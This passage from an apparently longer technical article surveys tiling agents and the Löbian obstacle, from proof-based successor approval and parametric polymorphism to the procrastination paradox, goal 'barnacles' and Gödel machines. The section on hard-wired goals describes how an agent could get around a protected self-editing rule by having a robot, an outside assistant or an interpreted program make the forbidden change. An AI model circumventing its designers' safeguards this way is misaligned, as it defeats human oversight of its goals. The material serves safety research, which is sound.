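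Consistency is enough when the goal is that something never happens, such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose the successor's system proves that an action will never destroy the world. If the action did destroy it at some step, PA could verify this by computing the world up to that step, and the successor's system would contradict itself. A parent that knows the successor's system is consistent can therefore accept the proof's conclusion. This assumes that a computer could in principle compute what happens up to any given step.

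The later agents also keep most of their mathematical strength. Logicians measure a system's strength by an ordinal, and this ordinal can't rise along the chain. Since ordinals can't keep falling forever, it eventually stops changing, and all later agents are equally strong by this measure.

The method covers more goals than it seems to at first. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply it to an agent that collects a payoff between 0 and 1 at every step and gives later steps less weight. The agent has a default plan and may replace it only if it can prove that the new plan is at least as good. Let $u_t$ and $v_t$ be the payoffs at step $t$ under the new plan and the default, and $\gamma_t$ the weight of that step, where all the weights add up to a finite total. The new plan is at least as good as the default exactly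 when, for all whole numbers $k$ and $m$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} \gamma_t u_t + \sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma_t v_t$$

The second sum on the left is the most the new plan could still earn after step $k$. For any particular $k$ and $m$, a computer can check the inequality if it can compute the payoffs, the weights and the total weight. If the new plan were worse, the inequality would fail for some pair $k$ and $m$. The comparison of two infinite futures therefore becomes a claim that no such pair exists, which is the kind of claim that consistency supports.

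Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the logicians Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with an endless chain of sound systems that each prove the next one consistent. They also show that trust in such a chain can extend to claims of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$", such as "every request eventually gets an answer". But no computer program could generate an endless chain of systems that are reliable on claims with one more layer, such as "for every fault there is a day after which it never recurs", and that each trust the next on those claims. This limit applies to agents that are programs and write their successors by computation.

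Łełyk and Walsh add that known chains of this sort generally rely on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural systems. Nobody would choose $T_0$ as a foundation for mathematics, and its only advantage over PA here is that it solves the problem of successors.

### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, keeps the same system throughout the chain. It adds to PA a new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. For every statement $\varphi(\kappa)$, the system has the axiom

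$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box[\varphi(\kappa)] \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

where $\Box$ refers to proofs in this same system. If the system proves something about κ, the agent may conclude it about κ − 1. That small loss keeps the system clear of Löb's theorem.

The system is sound for every whole number κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so everything the system proves is true as long as PA is sound. This makes the axioms true when κ is 1, so everything the system proves is true in that case too. The same reasoning leads from 1 to 2 and on through all the whole numbers.

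Now suppose that the parent and successor both act only when they can prove that an action causes no loss for κ further steps. The parent, A1, is considering building A0 at step 5, so it must prove that doing so causes no loss through step 5 + κ.

1. A0 will act at step 6. From A0's design, A1 knows that A0 acts only with a proof that no loss occurs through step 6 + κ.
2. If κ is above 0, A1 may accept the conclusion of that proof with κ − 1 in place of κ. No loss then occurs from step 6 through step 6 + (κ − 1), which is step 5 + κ.
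3. A1 checks for itself that building A0 causes no loss at step 5.
4. If κ is 0, the guarantee had to cover only step 5, so A1 has nothing more to prove.

A1 can therefore build A0 without knowing what A0 will do. A0 has the same system and criterion as A1, so the design tiles exactly. A0's guarantee starts one step later than A1's and, for the same κ, ends one step later.

It is still an odd thing for an agent to rely on. If κ were 7, A1 would be indifferent to a disaster at step 13, although its successor would not be. Nor can the agent assume that κ is probably huge. Putting "0 = 1" into the axiom shows that κ > 0 implies the system's own consistency, so a consistent system can't prove κ > 0, and as far as the agent can prove, its guarantee ends at the step on which it acts.

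An outside observer can reason that the agent's proofs hold for every value of κ, so its actions are safe forever. The agent can't draw that final conclusion. Its designers presumably wanted the loss never to happen, and they get this, but only through an argument the agent can't follow.

### Acting on what is assertible

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver responded to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff by giving agents a notion of assertibility in addition to proof. A sentence is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not it is a formal proof in some particular system. The notation $\text{As}[\varphi]$ means "$\varphi$ is assertible".

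One of Weaver's rules, *capture*, goes from $\varphi$ to $\text{As}[\varphi]$. He leaves out the reverse rule, from $\text{As}[\varphi]$ to $\varphi$, because it would endorse all justifications at once, including any that depend on the rule itself. A version of the liar paradox shows the danger. Let $L$ be the sentence "$L$ is not assertible". If $L$ holds, capture makes it assertible, which contradicts $L$. So $L$ is false, which means that $L$ is assertible. The reverse rule would then give $L$, and the system would have proved both $L$ and its negation. Weaver also gives up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because it leads to similar problems.

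In return, an agent can show that all its own theorems are assertible. The axioms are assertible and each rule of inference preserves assertibility, so the agent can go down any proof line by line. This gives it the general statement

$$\Box[\varphi] \rightarrow \text{As}[\varphi]$$

for its own system. Weaver proves that if the arithmetic one starts from is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that such a sentence is assertible.

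Suppose an agent has an assistant that uses the same system, and the assistant reports a proof that 2 and 6 are the right numbers for the registers. An ordinary proof-based agent learns only that a proof exists. It has to fetch the proof and check every line before it can act, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Under Weaver's *box rule*, $\text{As}[\varphi]$ permits any action that $\varphi$ permits, so the agent can act on the report without checking the proof.

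An agent might prove "$\varphi$ is true or $\varphi$ is provable" and have no way to find out which holds. With assertibility, both alternatives lead to $\text{As}[\varphi]$, so the agent can proceed. A simpler rule would let "$\varphi$ is provable" permit whatever $\varphi$ permits, but then the agent could use neither alternative as a permit, though the action is plainly justified.

Delegation is harder, because the parent must endorse in advance any judgement the successor might make. Weaver's simple answer is to let the successor think but not act, which makes it an assistant again. For an agent that edits itself, the equivalent could be restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

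His more ambitious answer uses repeated assertibility. Let $\text{As}^{k}[G]$ mean that $G$ is assertible $k$ times over, so that $\text{As}^{2}[G]$ is $\text{As}[\text{As}[G]]$. The parent may act if it proves that its action leads to $\text{As}^{k_1}[G]$, and the successor may act if it proves that its action leads to $\text{As}^{k_2}[G]$, where $k_1 = k_2 + 1$. When the successor acts, it therefore has a proof that its action leads to $\text{As}^{k_2}[G]$. By the general statement above, the parent can treat what the successor proved as assertible. By capture, it is also assertible that the successor performs the action. Together these give $\text{As}[\text{As}^{k_2}[G]]$, which is $\text{As}^{k_1}[G]$, so the parent may switch the successor on. The parent must also prove that the successor will do something, whereas in the registers example the successor could do nothing.

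The next agent needs a number $k_3$ that is one smaller than $k_2$, and ordinary whole numbers would eventually run out. Weaver therefore adds an endless list of symbols $k_1, k_2, k_3, \ldots$, each exactly one greater than the next, and never assigns them values. The list introduces no contradiction, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms and ordinary whole numbers can fit any finite part of the list. He suggests thinking of $k_1$ as a very large unspecified number. He also assumes, without a separate proof, that his earlier safety results carry over to this enlarged system.

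Weaver called the two earlier constructions clever but noted their "nonstandard flavor", and admitted that his own solution shares it. He thought this was probably unavoidable unless the problem changed. His agents also never conclude that the goal will be reached, only that this is assertible, with "it is assertible that" repeated some unspecified number of times.

### The button that nobody presses

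So far the difficulty has been giving a parent enough trust in its successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe what can happen when a parent has too much. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. It presses unless it can prove that the button will still be pressed if it waits. It reasons as follows.

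1. Suppose I wait. At the next step, my successor will either press the button or wait.
2. If my successor presses it, the button gets pressed.
3. If my successor waits, it must have proved that the button will get pressed later. I trust its proofs, so the button will get pressed later.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I may wait.

The agent waits. Its successor goes through the same four steps and waits too, as does every agent after that, so none of them ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*, named after people who always plan to do their work later.

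The third step goes from "there is a proof" to "it is true", which Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that uses the same system as its successor. An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC can't take this step, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

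Herreshoff's chain does bring it back, because $T_0$ contains the soundness schema for $T_1$. The first agent's belief about its line now has a practical effect. The agent wrongly expects that some distant successor will be left with plain PA, be unable to trust the agent after it, and have to press the button.

An agent that uses parametric polymorphism doesn't put off pressing the button forever. If the goal is to get the button pressed within κ steps, the agent can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case waiting would fail, so it presses. The sound chain in which each system proves only the consistency of the next also avoids the problem. Its agents trust their successors only on claims that something will never happen, and "the button will be pressed at some time" is a claim that something will happen.

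One objection is that every real agent has a finite number of steps ahead of it and cares at least a little about delay. With a deadline at step 1,000, the agent at that step has no successor to leave the button to, so it presses it. Giving less weight to later steps also gets the button pressed. Suppose the button pays 1 at every step from the moment it is pressed, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Pressing at once is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, while waiting even one step is worth at most 1, so a consistent system won't prove that waiting is as good.

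The objection seems right about how a real machine would probably behave, but the paradox is mainly a test of the reasoning. A person sees immediately that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a theory of trust that leads to the opposite conclusion contains a mistake. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also arises, in almost the same form, in a system by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to get around Löb's theorem.

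### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Engineers have proved important properties of large programs, including a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, despite Löb's theorem. They use *proof assistants*, programs that help people write formal proofs and check every step. They trust the proof assistant because it is small, well tested and based on familiar mathematics, and they don't require it to prove its own soundness. Critics of the work on Löb's theorem can reasonably ask why an AI system should need more than that.

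Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar brought the two kinds of work together in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They implemented the principle "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" in the proof assistant HOL4. This required the additional assumption that there is a *large cardinal*, an infinite size so great that ZFC can't prove one exists. With that assumption, HOL4 can construct a model of its own logic, a structure in which everything the logic proves is true. They then made sure that $\varphi$ had the same meaning inside the model as outside. An endless hierarchy of such assumptions allowed them to extend the method to parametric polymorphism, by then called *model polymorphism*.

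The implementation shows that a real proof assistant can carry out this kind of reasoning. It also partly supports the critics, since a stronger assumption gets around the obstacle for any one verification. The countdown needn't be a practical limit either, because an agent that started a trillion levels above ZFC could approve a patch every second for more than 30,000 years. Fallenstein and Soares say that all the finite levels above ZFC are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which set theorists commonly assume. They find this solution unsatisfying but think it may point toward a better one. A designer could also give the agent one rule for its actions and a separate rule for edits to itself, so that it never has to justify its proof system.

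The reply is that in ordinary verification, a person makes the final judgment. The proof assistant checks a proof, and an engineer concludes from this that the program is safe to run. In a chain of successors, the parent has to draw that conclusion about its successor, which then has to draw it about the next. Verifying one compiler doesn't show what kind of reasoning would justify a machine in doing this. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't establish that a machine would be stuck without an answer.

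In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares review the proof-based constructions and explain why they didn't start from expected utility, the more usual model of a rational agent. That model averages over everything an action could lead to, including whatever a successor would do, so it can't represent a parent that can't predict what its successor will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the report, quotes its summary in *New report* (2015). The summary concedes that real agents are unlikely to act on formal proofs alone, but offers proof as the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor.

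According to comments and replies published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, a reviewer of the HOL4 paper took MIRI to hold a stronger view: that the natural approaches to robust reasoning will resemble logic closely enough that whatever blocks proofs will also block practical reasoners. MIRI replied that this did not quite capture its position. The remaining disagreement is about how much a difficulty with proofs can teach anyone about agents that mostly don't use them. The button paradox in Christiano's system is a closely related difficulty that remained after the move to probabilities. However, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

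## Hard-wired goals and a separate rule for self-editing

A parent that completely trusts its successor's proofs still can't be sure that the successor shares its goal. In the registers example, A1 approves A0 once it has proved that building A0 leads either to G (the right pair of numbers) or to N (untouched registers). This proof doesn't rule out A0 requiring something else as well.

Suppose A0 acts only when it has proved that the action leads to N, or to G together with a further condition B. Anything that achieves both G and B achieves G, so A1's proof still works. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such an addition a *barnacle*.

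A single barnacle may do no harm. If B requires the smaller number to go in the first register, A0 can write 2 and 6 but not 6 and 2, and it still earns the 20 dollars. Suppose A0 instead builds a successor, which adds the condition that the first number must be above 3. That condition would also be harmless by itself, because 6 and 2 would satisfy it. But no correct pair meets both conditions, so the last agent leaves the registers at 0 and earns nothing, even though every agent in the chain had a valid proof that its successor was acceptable.

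Barnacles are also hard to remove. A0 must prove that any successor leads to either N or both G and B. It can't prove this of an agent with the plain goal G, because such an agent might write 6 and 2. So A0 would reject the successor that A1 would have preferred.

An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to keep extra goals out of its successor. Suppose the parent values outcomes by $U$, and the successor maximises $U + V$. The successor must choose between a job worth 20 by $U$ and 0 by $V$, and another worth 15 by $U$ and 8 by $V$. It takes the second, which totals 23 against 20, and the parent loses 5. Whenever $V$ changes a choice, the successor gives up the best option by $U$ for one that is no better and usually worse. Computing $V$ also takes memory and time even if it never changes a choice, so an added term always leaves the parent worse off.

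Real agents can rarely find the best possible action, and an agent that settles for "good enough" leaves room for extra goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an extreme example, in which an agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least $2 \times 10^{15}$ and finds an action that guarantees $10^{16}$. It may then choose a plan that takes this action with probability 30%, does nothing with probability 60%, and destroys $10^{16}$ units of utility with probability 10%. The plan is acceptable because its expected utility is $0.3 \times 10^{16} - 0.1 \times 10^{16} = 2 \times 10^{15}$. A successor could meet the same standard while also pursuing a goal of its own.

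### Copying the goal word for word

The obvious fix is to hard-wire the goal. The designers store its text in a protected part of the program and allow a self-edit only if the new version contains exactly the same text. A simple comparison would show that "G and B" differs from "G", which would catch the barnacle without any proof about what the successor will do. Self-edits would then have to meet a stricter rule than the agent's other actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give three reasons to doubt that this would work.

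One problem is defining where the agent ends. Suppose it orders a new processor. Ordering and receiving the processor look like ordinary actions, but once someone plugs it in, it may do most of the agent's thinking. If the designers define the agent as a particular set of chips, the strict rule never applies to the new one, and if they define it as everything that influences its decisions, the rule covers every book it reads. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's 2013 post announcing the paper, observed that any agent that takes in information is in a sense always modifying itself.

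Another is that a stored goal has no effect until other code reads it. Suppose A1's goal is stored as the text "sum 8, product 12", and A1 installs a new routine that mistakenly reads numbers in base 16, where "12" means eighteen. No two whole numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 18, so the new version can never achieve its goal, even though the stored text is unchanged.

To prevent this, the designers would have to freeze the number reader too, and then the arithmetic routines, the compiler and the processor. For a goal about the outside world, they would also have to freeze the part that recognises roads or people, which is probably one of the parts most in need of improvement. In his post, Yudkowsky said testing alone can't make some code safe, such as code that affects how an agent represents or interprets its goals, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

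A commenter on the post proposed a design that runs into this problem. It has a thinking algorithm, a decision algorithm that contains the goal, and a store of beliefs, and only the beliefs can change. The advantage is that the agent can't wreck itself through a foolish edit to its own code. But the commenter saw that the goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs. If the goal mentions "roads" and the agent starts to categorize the world differently, the word may no longer refer to what the designers meant, even though the goal's wording hasn't changed.

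The last problem is that the agent can have something else make the edit. If the strict rule forbids it to replace one of its memory chips, it could build a robot that replaces the chip, because building a robot is an ordinary action and only the looser rule applies. An agent with a built-in revulsion at changing its own code could do the same. Omohundro (2008) noted that such an agent could also put the new algorithm into an external "assistant" and call on it when needed.

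The outside machine can even be a program that runs inside the agent. A universal Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a programmable computer, follows a fixed table of rules and can imitate any other machine from a description. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter noted that it could also imitate a machine whose rules keep changing. An agent might likewise leave its protected code unchanged and do all its real thinking in another program that this code runs.

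This objection applies only if the agent wants to make the forbidden edit. If the agent would already reject the edit under its ordinary rule, the strict rule adds little, except as a backup in case the agent misjudges the edit. If the agent would make the edit under its ordinary rule, and it is capable, it has a reason to look for a way around the strict rule. In both cases, most of the safety has to come from the ordinary rule.

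### One rule for everything

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conclude that an agent should regard itself as part of the world and judge changes to itself by the same rule as any other action. This is the *naturalistic principle*. An agent that follows it considers what will happen if it installs the new processor, including what the enlarged agent will go on to do. It doesn't need to classify the processor as part of itself or as equipment.

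An edit that would make the agent stop building roads fails this test, and so does building a robot that would make the same edit. The agent can also approve a new number reader if it can show that the new version will still produce the right numbers. A ban on changing that code would prevent this replacement.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about curiosity. The commenter thought it more robust for an agent to seek information because it expects to make better decisions with it than because its designers gave it a fixed rule that information is good. The commenter's reason was that the first kind of agent can also tell when a fact isn't worth the trouble of finding out.

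The naturalistic principle doesn't remove barnacles by itself. An agent that applies "prove that the result is N or G" to everything will still accept a successor that also insists on B. Because the principle uses one rule for everything, any weakness in that rule affects self-edits too. This seems acceptable, given how easily an agent could get around a separate rule for self-editing, but the designers then need a better ordinary rule than the one in the registers example.

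### How two rules avoid the Löbian obstacle

Giving up the separate rule has another cost, because an agent with two rules can escape the Löbian obstacle. It helps to see first why a similar trick with one rule fails. Let $\text{Safe}(x)$ mean that action $x$ leads to N or G. One might call an action acceptable, written $\psi(x)$, if it is safe or if the agent's system proves that it is acceptable:

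$$\psi(x) \leftrightarrow \big(\text{Safe}(x) \lor \Box[\psi(x)]\big)$$

The definition does not guarantee safety, although it was meant to ensure that a series of such proofs eventually ends in a proof that the action is safe. It immediately gives $\Box[\psi(x)] \rightarrow \psi(x)$ for every action $x$, so by Löb's theorem the system proves $\psi(x)$ for every $x$. An agent with this rule could therefore write 3 and 5 and lose 1,000 dollars.

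Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's split version separates outward actions, such as writing to the registers, from self-edits. An action $a$ is acceptable under these conditions:

$$\psi(a) \leftrightarrow \begin{cases} a \rightarrow G & \text{if } a \text{ is an outward action} \\ a \rightarrow \forall b \in \text{Acts}\,\big(b \rightarrow \Box[\psi(b)]\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is a self-edit} \end{cases}$$

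$\text{Acts}$ is the set of actions open to the agent after the edit. The agent performs an action only if it has proved the action acceptable. To be acceptable, an outward action must achieve the goal, and a self-edit must leave behind an agent that acts only on proofs of acceptability. The parent can establish this from the new version's design, just as A1 established that A0 would obey its criterion of action. The parent never has to infer that a statement is true from the existence of a proof, which was the step that Löb's theorem blocked.

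The rule still excludes bad outward actions. For "write 3 and 5", $\psi$ is the statement that writing 3 and 5 makes the registers hold 2 and 6, and a consistent system that can do the arithmetic won't prove that. The new version can also have the same formal system and rule as the old one, so the design tiles without a countdown or an unexplained number κ.

In return, the agent can no longer draw any conclusion about whether a self-edit leads to the goal. It knows that its later versions will have proofs, but not that those proofs are right. An outside observer who trusts the system can draw that conclusion. The rule also doesn't cover the direct effects of an edit. A patch could pass the test for self-edits and still cause the loss if installing it happened to overwrite one of the registers.

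A more recent toy problem has much the same structure. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that must answer one of two questions. Either it is asked whether it wants some chocolate, or it is shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants every program in any chain of successors to accept the chocolate, and wants the first program to accept a wide range of successors.

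Payor first calls a program good if every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts with it takes the chocolate. A program that accepts only provably good successors then can't accept a copy of itself. To do so, it would have to prove that whatever it can prove good really is good, and that leads straight back to Löb's theorem. He therefore changes the definition:

$$\text{good}(X) \leftrightarrow X \text{ takes the chocolate, and } \forall Y\,\big(X \text{ accepts } Y \rightarrow \Box[\text{good}(Y)]\big)$$

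The new program takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when $\Box[\text{good}(Y)]$ holds. To accept its own copy, it has to prove that it takes the chocolate, which it does by construction, and that $\Box[\text{good}(Y)]$ implies $\Box[\text{good}(Y)]$, which is trivial. It also accepts the original program and every successor the original program would have accepted.

Payor's program rejects some successors that look equally safe. Suppose a candidate accepts $Y$ whenever it finds a proof that a proof of $Y$'s goodness exists. To accept this candidate, the program would have to show that whenever such a proof exists, a direct proof of $Y$'s goodness exists too, and it can't. Payor describes the solution as brittle and specific to the problem, and says that someone else proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

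In the chocolate problem, whoever asks the question also tells the program which rule applies. An agent in the world has to work this out for itself. If building a separate machine counts as an outward action, the parent must prove that the machine will achieve G, and it runs into the Löbian obstacle again. Such an agent could keep modifying itself indefinitely but could never approve a separate, identical agent. If building the machine counts as a self-edit, the parent can approve it, but no longer considers how the construction affects the rest of the world. A split rule therefore does make replacement different from gradual self-editing, but only because the designers drew a line between them.

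### Checking only what changed

Small edits have a practical advantage whichever rule the agent uses, because the parent may be able to reuse what it has already proved about the unchanged parts. If an edit changes one part of a thousand-part program, and four other parts depend on it, the parent has to check only those five. With a successor designed from scratch, it could have to check all thousand.

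The split between suggester and checker reduces the work further, since A1 can replace its suggester with a far more intelligent one without proving anything new about safety. To install a faster checker, A1 has to prove that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would have accepted. This is a claim about two short programs, and A1 can prove it without deciding whether the theorems they approve are true.

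Under the split rule, that comparison completes most of the argument, since the new version will still act only on valid proofs. Under a single rule, the comparison helps less, because A1 still faces the Löbian obstacle no matter how small the edit is.

Reusing old proofs also requires an accurate list of which parts depend on which. With the faulty number reader, for example, the text of the goal hadn't changed, but A1 would still have had to recheck it because its meaning depends on the new routine. Reuse means that if the designers made a mistake in a part that nobody edits, every later check will skip it. A complete redesign takes more work to verify, but it gives the parent a reason to recheck everything.

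### When a separate rule could be enough

The objections to hard-wired goals are weaker for a program that never alters its hardware. Its designers can define a self-edit as any change to a certain region of memory, and the processor can block writes to the protected part of that region. Because the processor is never replaced, the boundary of that region stays clear, and each machine instruction keeps the same meaning from one version to the next. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code, is usually described as running on fixed hardware.

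For the registers task, the protected part could be quite small, containing only the text of the goal, the number reader, the proof checker and the wiring to the registers. Everything else could change as freely as the untrusted suggester, because the protected code controls the output. Storing the goal in protected memory would not protect anything if some other program controlled the output.

This works because the task is narrow. The goal "sum 8, product 12" means the same thing however clever the program becomes, and the program can affect the world only by writing two numbers. But a program that designs roads needs a goal whose meaning depends on its picture of the world, and a program that can send messages can ask someone else to build a version of itself that it is forbidden to build.

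Some researchers may still prefer to accept a fixed part because it simplifies the problem. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post looking for people to work on tiling agents, one reader suggested assuming a "fixed meta level", a learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. The reader thought this might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI has desirable properties, but granted that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence.

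In the design with fixed algorithms and changeable beliefs, such an assumption requires a thinking algorithm flexible enough that the right beliefs could make it extremely intelligent, but rigid enough that no beliefs could make it do something terrible. The store of beliefs would also have to hold every kind of belief the agent might ever need, since nobody could later update the algorithm to handle a new kind.

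## Programs that rewrite themselves in place

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can overwrite any of its own code, including the code that decides whether to make an edit. The program edits itself while it runs, and makes an edit only after it has proved that the edit is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, named the design after Gödel because it relies on Gödel's method for making a formal system refer to itself.

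### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine's hardware runs in cycles, numbered from 1 to a final cycle $T$. Its initial program has two main parts, which share the processor. The *solver* reads inputs from the outside world and sends outputs to it, for example to a robot's motors. The first solver can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* looks for ways to rewrite the program, including the proof searcher itself, and for proofs that a rewrite would help.

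The proofs start from axioms that the designers store in the program. These cover:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one cycle to the next;
- what the designers know about the environment, which may be no more than a range of possible probabilities;
- which inputs count as rewards, what each action costs, and how these add up to the utility that the machine should maximise;
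- the exact contents of memory at cycle 1, and so the text of the initial program;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

A program can contain its own full description because, as Schmidhuber points out, it can include a routine that prints its code.

In the usual version, the utility at cycle $t$ is the expected total of the rewards still to come, given the state $s$ of the machine and the state $Env$ of its environment:

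$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\,\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

A candidate rewrite is itself a program, called *switchprog*. Before the machine runs it, the searcher must prove a *target theorem*:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

Here $t_1$ is a particular cycle in the near future, and ⊕ means that the switchbit, one bit of the machine's memory, has the value shown. If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over, and if it is 0, the current program keeps running and its searcher looks for other rewrites. The theorem therefore states that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

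### One rewrite, step by step

Schmidhuber suggests starting the machine with AIXI(t,l), an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that examines every proof up to a certain length before it does anything else. He then puts the machine in a world where the best possible life is to press a lever over and over.

Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 cycles, a press takes one cycle and yields 1, and nothing yields more. The solver's preparations will last until cycle 900,000. A rewrite could go as follows.

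1. The searcher tries out a *proof technique*, a short program that writes proofs. This one puts a loop that presses the lever into scratch memory and names it as the candidate.
2. The technique copies axioms into the proof. They give the payment for a press, the effect of each instruction in the loop, and the solver's code.
3. By applying rules of inference to these lines, it derives that the loop earns 1 in every remaining cycle and that the solver won't press the lever in the next one.
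4. It may also read part of the machine's current memory and add what it finds to the proof. Schmidhuber allows this because running a computation is sometimes the fastest way to learn its result.
5. The proof ends with the target theorem for $t_1$ = 10,000.
6. A checking routine confirms that the last line has the right form and that there is still time before cycle 10,000. It sets the switchbit to 1, waits until that cycle has passed, and hands control to the loop.

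The technique can extend the proof only through a few fixed instructions, none of which can add an invalid line, so the machine doesn't need to recheck the whole proof at the end. The theorem applies to a specific cycle because checking and switching take time, and a worthwhile rewrite may stop being worthwhile a moment later.

From cycle 10,001 on, the loop earns 990,000. If the machine kept searching instead, it would lose at least one cycle to the solver's preparations, and no later program could recover that cycle. It would therefore earn at most 989,999. This bound is enough to prove the theorem, so the machine never has to calculate the exact amount it would have earned by searching.

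### What global optimality is relative to

Schmidhuber argues that taking the first improvement found isn't short-sighted, because the value of searching on includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose the first candidate were a loop that pressed the lever only every second cycle and never searched again, earning 495,000. If the searcher was going to find the faster loop by cycle 20,000, searching on would be worth about 980,000. The target theorem for the slow loop would then be false, and a machine with sound axioms couldn't prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite that passes the test *globally optimal*.

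A rewrite is globally optimal only in the sense that, if the axioms are consistent, making it scores higher under the machine's current utility function than waiting for this particular searcher to find something better. A mediocre rewrite can therefore be globally optimal even when a far better program exists, if the searcher wouldn't reach that program within the machine's lifetime. The axioms also have to describe the world correctly. If they falsely imply that pressing a lever yields utility, the machine can prove that it should spend its life pressing the lever.

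The first searcher would be extremely slow. It assigns each proof technique a probability, lower for longer techniques, and divides its time accordingly. If techniques are written in a language of ten instructions, one that is 20 instructions long could have a probability of $10^{-20}$. The search is then guaranteed only to finish within about $10^{20}$ times the time needed to run that technique alone. Schmidhuber expects the machine to reduce such factors by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first useful proof at the original speed.

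### When an edit amounts to a replacement

A rewrite can be as small as giving the searcher a larger share of the processor, or it can replace the solver, the axioms, the searcher and the utility function all at once. In the lever example, the machine drops its solver and stops looking for proofs, and Schmidhuber notes that in such a dull world it may delete most of its original software. The remaining program is a successor in every respect except that it runs on the parent's hardware. The hardware can change too. For example, a machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend ten years building a faster computer.

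Unlike the agent with a separate rule for self-edits, the Gödel machine applies one test to all of these changes. The test also accounts for later rewrites, since the expected utility of switching to a new program is lower if that program would later make a disastrous change to itself. Schmidhuber says this removes the need for further levels of supervision, in which one program checks the changes made by another.

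The same test protects the machine's goal. People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could install a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards. He replied that it would first have to prove the change useful according to its present utility function, under which the new function's rewards don't count. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, applied here as a condition on every rewrite.

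### Whether the machine can trust its own searcher

The agent that Fallenstein and Soares studied, which departs from its default plan only with a proof, is a close relative of the Gödel machine. Before installing a new version of itself with the same architecture, it has to establish two facts about the world, namely what the installation will do and that the new default plan is at least as good as the old one. It also has to establish that the new version will never do worse than the new default plan, but if both versions use the same formal system, the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving this.

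They describe a Gödel machine as an agent of this kind that plans by default to remain a Gödel machine. The obstacle then affects both sides of the target theorem. On the switching side, the machine can't prove that a new program is reliable if that program will also act on proofs from the same axioms.

To justify a rewrite, the machine has to prove that the value of continuing to search is low enough. If its axioms were inconsistent, the searcher could prove the target theorem for any program, and by luck it might pick the best one possible. The machine can't rule out this possibility because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any rewrite strictly better than continuing to search.

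That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because the lever example is an exception. The loop doesn't prove anything, so the machine doesn't need to trust its reasoning, and even the luckiest later discovery couldn't make up for the lost cycle. But few rewrites are the best possible from the moment they start, so the argument about a lucky inconsistency still applies to most of them.

The argument also casts doubt on one of Schmidhuber's own examples, a patch that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. He suggests its benefit may be easy to prove. But the patched machine would still act on proofs from the same axioms, so the original machine apparently can't approve the patch, just as A1 couldn't approve a faster search routine. The rewrites that are easiest to justify may therefore be the ones that end the search, as the lever loop does.

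Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and adds that without a proof humans couldn't do much either. That comparison is less convincing here, since a person who believes the axioms are sound can see that the patch is harmless. He also proposes a probabilistic version, which avoids some worries about consistency because a prediction with probability below 1 can fail without contradicting the axioms. That helps when the machine's predictions about the world fail, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to trust its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares mention that the machine could instead rewrite itself only into versions with weaker systems, which would bring back the countdown from PA+$n$.

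### How far the implementation got

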